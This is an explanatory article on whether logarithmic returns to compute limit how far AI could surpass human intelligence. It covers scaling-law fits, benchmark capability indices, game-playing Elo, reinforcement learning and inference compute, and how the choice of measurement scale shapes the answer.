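# Logarithmic returns to compute and brain size, and how far AI could surpass human intelligence

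## What is the argument from logarithmic returns?

AI systems generally get better when their developers give them more computation, but developers typically have to multiply the computation by ten for each moderate improvement. This pattern is called logarithmic returns, and some people infer from it that even a vastly larger computer would run an AI only somewhat more able than a person. The inference matters for forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of mental work.

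Human evolution seems to suggest the opposite. A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people have worked out the laws of physics and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools out of sticks. If such a small increase in brain size went with such a large difference in achievement, one might expect a thousandfold increase in computation to make a large difference too.

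### Orders of magnitude and kinds of returns

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. A brain three to four times larger is about half an order of magnitude larger, because the base-10 logarithms of 3 and 4 are 0.48 and 0.60.

The effect of an extra order of magnitude of input depends on how output scales with input. With linear returns, ten times the input gives ten times the output. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor, usually a smaller one. The power law in this table is a square root. With logarithmic returns, multiplying the input by a fixed factor only adds a fixed amount to the output.

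| Input | Output, linear returns | Output, power law | Output, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 4 |

Logarithmic returns mean that A = a + b × log₁₀(C), where A is the ability, C is the resource, a is a constant and b is the ability gained from each tenfold increase in C. The gain depends only on the ratio by which C grows, so going from 1 to 10 adds as much ability as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step requires adding a hundred times as much of the resource.

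A power law with a very small exponent looks much like a logarithm over a limited range. If output grew as the 0.05th power of input, the four rows of the table would read 1, 1.12, 1.26 and 1.41, which are nearly equal steps. The steps keep growing, though, so over enough orders of magnitude the power law grows much larger than the logarithm.

Charts of AI progress can hide how steeply the required computation grows. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced its reasoning model o1 with two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest. Each chart's horizontal axis shows computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. The points climb steadily, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people got excited because they misread such results. A straight line on such a chart means that the computation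 needed grows exponentially as accuracy rises by equal amounts.

### Compute, and the size of a brain

In AI, "compute" means the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out. Training compute goes into making a model, and inference compute goes into running the finished model on a task. A developer can increase either one. For example, a model that "thinks" for longer before it answers uses more inference compute but needs no new training.

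Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of hardware. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a third of the operations, the same computers can do the work of three times as many, so effective compute triples. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold, or one order of magnitude a year. If returns are logarithmic, this exponential growth in effective compute raises ability by the same amount, b, every year.

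Brains have no equally obvious thing to count. Volume is the easiest to measure, and the comparison with chimpanzees usually refers to it. Neurons are more directly related to thinking, but species pack them at different densities (some birds have a remarkable number in a very small head), and not all of them do intellectual work. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which only 16 billion are in the cerebrum, according to *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a blog post that compares brains with AI models. A mouse has 70 to 100 million in all, roughly a thousandth of the human number. Synapses, the connections between neurons, are probably the nearest counterpart to a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but they are the hardest to count.

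Training compute also differs from size, because it depends on both how large a model is and how much data it learns from. To get the best model from a given amount of compute, developers increase both together, so ten times the compute gives a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much data. By that rule, a brain three times larger that also learns from about three times as much experience corresponds to one order of magnitude more training compute, or half an order if only size is counted. The conversion is crude, but it makes the evolutionary step from an ape's brain to a human's roughly the size of one tenfold increase in AI training compute.

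### The argument for a limited gap

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of the premise in February 2025. A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it, he wrote in *Three Observations*, a short essay on the economics of AI. The resources he had in mind were chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. The argument for a limited gap adds a claim about how far those resources can grow:

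1. The ability of an AI system rises with the logarithm of the resources that go into it.
2. Those resources can grow by only so many more orders of magnitude.
3. So the gap between people and the most capable AI that anyone could build has a ceiling, and it may be modest.

Altman himself does not draw this conclusion. He accepts that returns are logarithmic and still expects enormous consequences. He adds to his first observation that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and still get predictable gains. His third observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for investment to stop.

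Biology offers some support for the first premise. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, thought it very likely that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns. Brains also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories that a resting person burns. For AI, the premise is less settled than Altman suggests. Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. Capabilities might grow linearly while effective compute grows exponentially, or they might grow in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially. They think nobody can yet give a definitive answer, and that the truth may lie anywhere in between.

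The argument depends heavily on its second premise, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Any ceiling on an AI with logarithmic returns therefore has to come from running out of resources. Roman Yampolskiy made the general point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Each term is smaller than the one before, yet the sum grows without limit. But the sum grows like a logarithm, so the lack of a limit makes little difference in practice. It passes 10 after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million.

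Yampolskiy was answering Toby Walsh, who had argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that machine intelligence may run into limits. Some are physical, like the speed of light, and others come from the complexity of intelligence itself. Walsh saw no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to such a limit, but also little reason to think that the limits must be far above us.

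Even if both premises are true, they only establish that the gap has an upper limit. Whether the gap is modest depends on the slope b, the ability gained per order of magnitude. If N orders of magnitude remain, they add b × N to the ability AI already has, so ten orders of magnitude could add a little or a great deal. Logarithmic returns are compatible with any positive b, which is why people have tried to estimate it in familiar units, including IQ points in August 2026.

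### The argument from the human–ape gap

The opposing argument starts from the one case in which nature produced a much more capable species from something like an ape. It runs as follows:

1. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and otherwise broadly similar.
2. People achieve enormously more than chimpanzees do.
3. The difference in size accounts for much of the difference in achievement.
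4. AI developers can increase compute by much more than the equivalent of that difference.
5. So AI could come to stand as far above people as people stand above chimpanzees, or further.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, defend the conclusion in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single number and that progress can hit bottlenecks. But they reply that human intelligence has plenty of limitations too, and it still put people on the Moon. "A qualitative gap could still open up between them and us," they write of future AI systems. This version of the argument requires only the claim that bottlenecks are unlikely to be just above the human level. It doesn't require the third premise, though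 Yudkowsky has argued from brain size elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one considers large groups of AI systems working together.

The two arguments are less opposed than they look. Suppose that ability grows with the logarithm of training compute, and that the step from ape to human was about one order of magnitude and caused the whole human–ape gap. Then b equals one human–ape gap per order of magnitude, and ten more orders of magnitude would add ten more such gaps. That would be a large gain even though the returns are logarithmic. So someone who expects a small gap has to believe that an order of magnitude adds much less ability in AI than it did in evolution, that brain size did not make the difference between apes and humans, or that few orders of magnitude remain.

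### Where the two sides disagree

Their disagreement comes down to the yardstick, the cause of the human–ape gap, and the orders of magnitude still available.

Altman's sentence doesn't specify a unit, so whether returns are logarithmic depends on how intelligence is measured. If a test score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute, the same systems show linear returns when the measure is ten to the power of the score. How wide the human range looks also depends on the scale. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander describes a picture he once found convincing, in which the distance from mouse to chimpanzee is immense and the distance from an average person to Einstein is trivial. An AI that climbed such a scale at a steady rate would pass through the whole human range very quickly.

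In chess, by contrast, the range of human skill is more than three times as wide as the gap between the best human and the best possible machine. Players have Elo ratings, and a given difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), an essay against comparing future AI's lead over people with people's lead over chimpanzees, puts an early beginner at about 300, the best human rating ever at 2882, and the best possible machine at about 3600. Chess is one game, as Vinding says, and a game with a natural ceiling may be a poor guide to science or politics. The returns to compute also depend on the task. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that compute helps greatly with well-structured problems such as theorem proving and coding, but has diminishing returns in messier real-world domains.

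AI developers disagree about what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that they compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is closely related to loss, the quantity that developers try to reduce in the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which perplexity leaves out. A forecaster who relied on perplexity alone would have seen little progress in years when the models became far more useful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven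 times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Vinding rejects the idea that larger individual brains explain most of the human–ape gap. He notes that chimpanzees beat people at some working-memory tasks and that a single human brain achieves little in isolation. He thinks the decisive changes were symbolic language and technology that accumulates over generations, each of which was a step from nothing to something and so could happen only once. If he is right, the evolutionary case is little evidence of what more compute would do. But if larger brains made language and culture possible, a further increase in size might make possible something that people lack. The LessWrong post *scaling laws vs individual differences* raises another puzzle by observing that people differ greatly in intellectual performance even though their brain volumes vary less than twofold.

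Estimates of how many orders of magnitude are still available are rough. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by ten orders of magnitude in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates about twelve for training over the same period if AI systems start to improve AI software in a self-reinforcing loop. It also estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, counting the computation that a brain performs by adulthood. If that is right, the brain shows that learning about five orders of magnitude more efficient is physically possible, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the limit to be well beyond the brain.

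Some of the growth behind these figures can't last. Investment that rises 2.5 times a year would be more than 9,000 times larger after ten years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that progress could stall at the limits of a particular technology long before it reaches any limit of physics, because the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of that chip. Progress would then resume if someone found a better technology.

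Developers also won't put every order of magnitude of effective compute into smarter models. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains that they can use the gains from better algorithms to run more copies of a system, run it faster, or make it more intelligent, and that in practice they would mix all three. Extra copies and speed don't make any one copy more intelligent, though a million fast copies of a human-level researcher would still be formidable.

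## How does AI performance grow with compute?

The most exact measurements of how AI improves with compute are of loss. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is roughly 7.

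### The loss formula

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as models grow. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and data should grow in the same proportion. Kaplan's team had planned every training run for the same length, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

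To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times its data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. The formula behind the rule is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
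- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results of many training runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. More compute can shrink only the last two terms, which add up to 0.247 and are called the reducible loss.

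Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The size term then shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.34, or 1.48, and the data term by 3.16^0.28, or 1.38. The reducible loss falls 29 percent, from 0.247 to 0.175, but total loss falls less than 4 percent, from 1.94 to 1.86.

This is a power law that approaches a floor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so the first three increases reduce the loss by 0.072, 0.051 and 0.036. A logarithm would reduce it by 0.072 every time, so it would reach the floor after about three and a half tenfold increases and then fall below it, which is impossible. The two curves are hard to tell apart over one order of magnitude of compute, but they differ greatly over five.

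Returns to compute are logarithmic if we measure progress by the logarithm of the reducible loss. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.71, its logarithm falls by the same amount every time. This measure suits someone who considers every halving of the reducible loss equally impressive. The drop in the loss itself shrinks toward zero with each further tenfold increase, and the formula doesn't determine which measure to use.

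### What later fits changed

The formula has survived, but its constants have changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and the published exponents were rounded too much. The old constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann's team had used.

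The corrected floor is higher, and models approach it faster. Ten times the compute now cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss, original constants | Reducible loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.046 |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains another fit, for a different collection of text, with both exponents equal to 0.353, which gives a cut of 33 percent. The rule about growing size and data together also follows from the exponents being nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of data to size varies with compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is zero when the exponents match.

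The formula's shape is also slightly wrong. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts that extra data will reduce the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues found that increasing size and data together reduces loss more than the formula predicts. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, and this one extra constant made predictions 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. The original formula is least accurate for models whose size and data are badly out of balance. Such models are common because developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make it cheap to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

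Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good curves.

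Some of that disagreement comes from careless fitting, since the standard method often misses the best fit. But Mlodozeniec and Frei made an artificial example in which two curves, both within 1 percent of the best possible fit, disagreed by a factor of 75. So a forecast about two and a half orders of magnitude ahead can be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in the compute required. The formula is therefore useful for planning the next model, but much less useful for predicting the effect of ten more orders of magnitude of compute.

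### Why test scores follow an S-curve

Lower loss is only useful if it makes a model better at doing things. Researchers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which a model scores between 0 and 100 percent. A plot of the score against the logarithm of compute is usually an S-curve. A weak model fails nearly every problem, so making it somewhat better hardly changes the score. In the middle of the curve, each improvement lets the model solve many more problems. The curve flattens again when only a few hard or faulty problems remain.

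A single benchmark is therefore a misleading measure of returns to compute. Someone who sees only the bottom of the curve may conclude that compute doesn't help, and someone who sees only the middle may expect the fast gains to last. Once scores level off at the top, the benchmark can't show whether the model is still improving, because it doesn't measure ability beyond its hardest problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind. Their model of a score is

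score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the capability of the AI model, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. This is close to item response theory, which testing organizations use to compare students who sat different exams, except that Ho and colleagues used average scores on whole benchmarks instead of answers to single questions.

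No AI model has taken every benchmark, but the tests overlap. If models X and Y took one test, and Y and Z took another, then X and Z can be compared through Y. Ho and colleagues fed 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a program that adjusted every c, d and s until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. They put no information about compute or dates into the fit, so any relation they found between capability and compute wasn't built in.

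The method treats ability as one number, which is only roughly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained about 81 percent of the variation.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It switched the index to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible values, in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

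### What ten times the compute adds to the index

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared large and small models from the same family, which share data and training methods. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. On average, capability rose by 0.39 units on their original scale for every tenfold increase in training compute. The estimates for the individual families were 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28.

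Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart on the old scale and are 20 points apart on the current index, so one unit equals roughly 24 points. Ten times the training compute therefore adds about 9 points, or between 7 and 11 depending on the family. That is a little less than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The estimate comes from fairly old models whose developer published how much compute it used, which most leading developers no longer do. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one participant noted that compute data are limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Denain (2025) had to leave many of the best models out of *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* for the same reason. The 9-point estimate could therefore be quite wrong for the systems of late 2026.

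How much 9 points matter on a given test depends on the test. In its explanation of the index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21 per point. WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. If a model starts at 10 percent on each and gains 9 points with every tenfold increase in compute, its scores go like this:

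| Training compute | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 42% | 19% |
| 100 | 83% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 49% |

The percentages rise unevenly, but each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, which is 6.6 on ARC-AGI and about 2.1 on WeirdML. So when the index rises with the logarithm of compute, the odds of success on any one benchmark rise as a power of compute.

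### Games

Games avoid some of the problems with benchmarks because a player can keep improving long after it beats everyone else. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in the stronger player's favor.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI players of many sizes at Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On each board, players with very little compute were no better than random. Above some threshold, strength rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, until it levelled off at perfect play. Between the threshold and perfect play, a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three.

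The slope was about the same on every board, but each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. So the game set the ceiling on performance in Hex, and the same kind of AI could improve much more on a larger board.

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied the history of progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They found that computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in each field, and that steady improvement took exponentially growing computing power in all five. This is weaker evidence than Jones's, because programmers also found better methods over the same decades, and the two causes are harder to separate in historical data than in an experiment. But it covers practical fields in which nobody chose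 the measure of success to suit AI.

On both the Elo scale and the Epoch index, a fixed difference in score multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. This may partly explain why both rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In Hex, a tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo points, which gives a player odds of about 18 to 1 of beating an opponent with a tenth of the compute.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

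Apart from the historical record, the evidence so far concerns training compute, which for language models mostly means pre-training. Since late 2024, developers have also increasingly used compute for longer reasoning at inference and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared the returns to all three in October 2025. He began with two charts that OpenAI released with o1, each of which seems to cover about a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Since the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement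 learning. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fitted this fairly well, with accuracy rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

To include pre-training, Ord used the early GPT models, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. He cited estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute.

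| Kind of compute | Increase that takes contest accuracy from 20% to 80% | Increase that matches one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | no estimate | 100 times |
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Ord thought reinforcement learning had been good value anyway, because developers started with so little of it. He assumed that it had added about 1 percent to the cost of training o1, so using ten times more for o3 would have added only about 10 percent. But xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase from there would multiply the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord also believed that pre-training had stalled, so he expected most further gains from compute to come from inference, which developers pay for every time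 someone uses the model.

The figures in the middle column are reasonably well supported. Accuracy follows an S-curve, so odds are safer to compare than percentages, and when measured in odds, the slope for reinforcement learning in the o1 charts is still half the slope for inference. In the longer o3 chart, going from 20 to 80 percent accuracy takes about 4,500 times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is fairly close to 10,000. The figures in the right-hand column are much less certain. Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the inference compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute could replace 225 times the inference compute and, by Ord's method, about 50,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, instead of a million.

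Figures published in December 2026 allow another check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared pre-training loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning, with a capability index whose values are close to Epoch AI's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these values for four OpenAI models:

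| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

These losses are on a different scale from Chinchilla's. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. At 9 points per tenfold increase in pre-training compute, a gain that large would take about 50 times as much. If Ord is right that o1's reinforcement learning used very little compute, it produced this gain with far less compute than additional pre-training would have needed, although o1's longer answers cost users more.

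The step from o1 to o3 is a better test of Ord's ratios, because he estimated that o3 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. If matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, then ten times the reinforcement learning should produce a third of the gain from ten times the pre-training, or about 3 points. The actual gain was 6.5 points on Kaplan's index and 4.4 on Epoch AI's. Better methods and longer reasoning probably account for part of the gain, so it doesn't refute Ord, but it suggests that the millionfold figure is too pessimistic.

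Ord's belief that pre-training had stalled looks weaker. One of his reasons was that GPT-4.5 seemed a smaller advance on GPT-4 than earlier models had been on their predecessors. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 was 0.49 units ahead of GPT-4. That is more than the 0.39 units that models within the Llama families gained from ten times the compute, but GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better algorithms, so the comparison doesn't settle whether he was right about it. Cotra and Denain have since found that pre-training loss fell faster from early 2026, which means pre-training was still producing gains a year after Ord wrote.

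Changes that require little extra training can also improve performance as much as a large increase in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as giving a model a calculator or asking it to reason step by step, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques, it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times, though often only on a narrow set of tasks. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training.

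These gains make it harder to infer the returns to compute from the history of AI. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A forecaster who attributed all 14 points to larger training runs would overestimate how much each tenfold increase in training compute raises the score.

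### Why returns might be slow

Nobody has a complete explanation of why AI needs so much more compute for each improvement, but there are several partial ones.

Ordinary statistics partly explains the diminishing returns. When an average is estimated from a random sample, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times the data. Based on similar results, Hoffmann and colleagues expected the exponents in their formula to be about one half. If both were one half, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 44 percent. The exponents they measured were lower, and they urged researchers to find training methods that raise them.

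Reinforcement learning also provides far less information per operation than pre-training, less than a ten-thousandth as much by Ord's estimate. In pre-training a model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

Many problems also require a search through possibilities that multiply at every step. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead means examining about 35 times as many positions. Ten times the compute therefore extends the search by only about two-thirds of a move. The best pruning methods skip lines of play that can't affect the decision, which reduces the multiplier from 35 to about 6, so ten times the compute adds about 1.3 moves. In both cases the depth of the search grows with the logarithm of compute. Searches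 for proofs, plans and computer programs branch in much the same way.

But the slope depends on how well the program searches. If good judgement narrowed each position to two moves worth considering, ten times the compute would let the program look 3.3 moves further ahead. So even if exponential search spaces make returns logarithmic, a system that learns which possibilities to ignore gains more ability from each tenfold increase in compute.

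The last explanation is that the skills a model still lacks are the rare ones. Suppose a model needs a thousand examples to learn a skill. A skill that comes up once in every million tokens then takes a billion tokens to learn, and one that comes up once in every ten million takes ten billion. Models learn common skills like grammar early, and each later skill takes more data and improves fewer predictions.

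Eric Michaud and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2023 that can reproduce the power law. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. The number of skills a model learns then grows as D^(2/3), so ten times the data lets it learn about 4.6 times as many. The loss from the skills it still lacks shrinks as 1/D^(1/3), an exponent within the range researchers have measured for β. The 1.5 is chosen to give this result, and real skills don't come in such neat units. Even so, the example shows that the number of things a model can do can grow quickly while its loss falls slowly. Ten times the data might reduce its total loss by only a few percent while it learns several times as many skills, most of them too rare to affect the average much.

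## Does the answer depend on how ability is measured?

Whether returns to compute are logarithmic depends on which resource and which measure of ability we choose. Earthquakes, similarly, can be measured by ground movement or by magnitude. At a given distance, the ground moves ten times as far in a magnitude 7 earthquake as in a magnitude 6 one, so magnitude rises with the logarithm of the movement. Both measures rank earthquakes in the same order, but they give very different impressions of how much worse the bigger one is.

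### Changing the scale

A change of scale is order-preserving if every system that scored higher than another still does afterwards. Suppose a system's ability is A = log₁₀(C), where C is its compute. If we report 10^A instead, the score grows linearly with compute. If we report 2 to the power of 10^A, which equals 2^C, it grows exponentially. All three scales rank the systems in the same order.

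The same problem affects comparisons between species. If a researcher gives a mouse, a chimpanzee and a person scores of 1, 2 and 3, the person is as far above the chimpanzee as the chimpanzee is above the mouse. Raising ten to the power of each score gives 10, 100 and 1,000, and the gap between person and chimpanzee is then ten times the gap between chimpanzee and mouse. Both sets of numbers rank the animals in the same order, so the ranking is no reason to prefer either. The claim that AI will stand as far above people as people stand above chimpanzees therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the scale.

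Changing the scale used to measure ability doesn't change how often a system succeeds at a particular task. An AI that proves a certain kind of theorem 80 percent of the time will still do so if its ability is scored differently. A scale is therefore useful to the extent that it makes such success rates easy to predict.

The answer also depends on which resource ability is plotted against. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms produced much of the models' improvement, so a chart of their ability against raw training compute would show much steeper returns than a chart against effective compute.

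### From accuracy to task length

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is p^n. It falls to one half when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If any wrong step fails a task and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model do tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

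Now suppose that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate to a fifth. The same improvement looks like this on four yardsticks:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Success on a 1,000-step task | Steps at 50% success | Logarithm of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.004% | 69 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 14% | 346 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 99.96% | 67% | 1,733 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 99.992% | 92% | 8,664 | 3.94 |

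Accuracy per step barely changes. Success on the long task follows an S-curve, task length grows as a power law, and only the last column shows logarithmic returns.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. They also tested real models on long tasks in which each model had to keep a running total of numbers it looked up in a table. The researchers supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect at a single step.

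The experiment also showed that the formula's assumption of a constant error rate is wrong. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the text it is reading. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. So a model's accuracy on one step isn't enough to predict how long a task it can finish.

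### Task length in practice

The evaluation nonprofit METR gives AI systems more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. For each system, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's own working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

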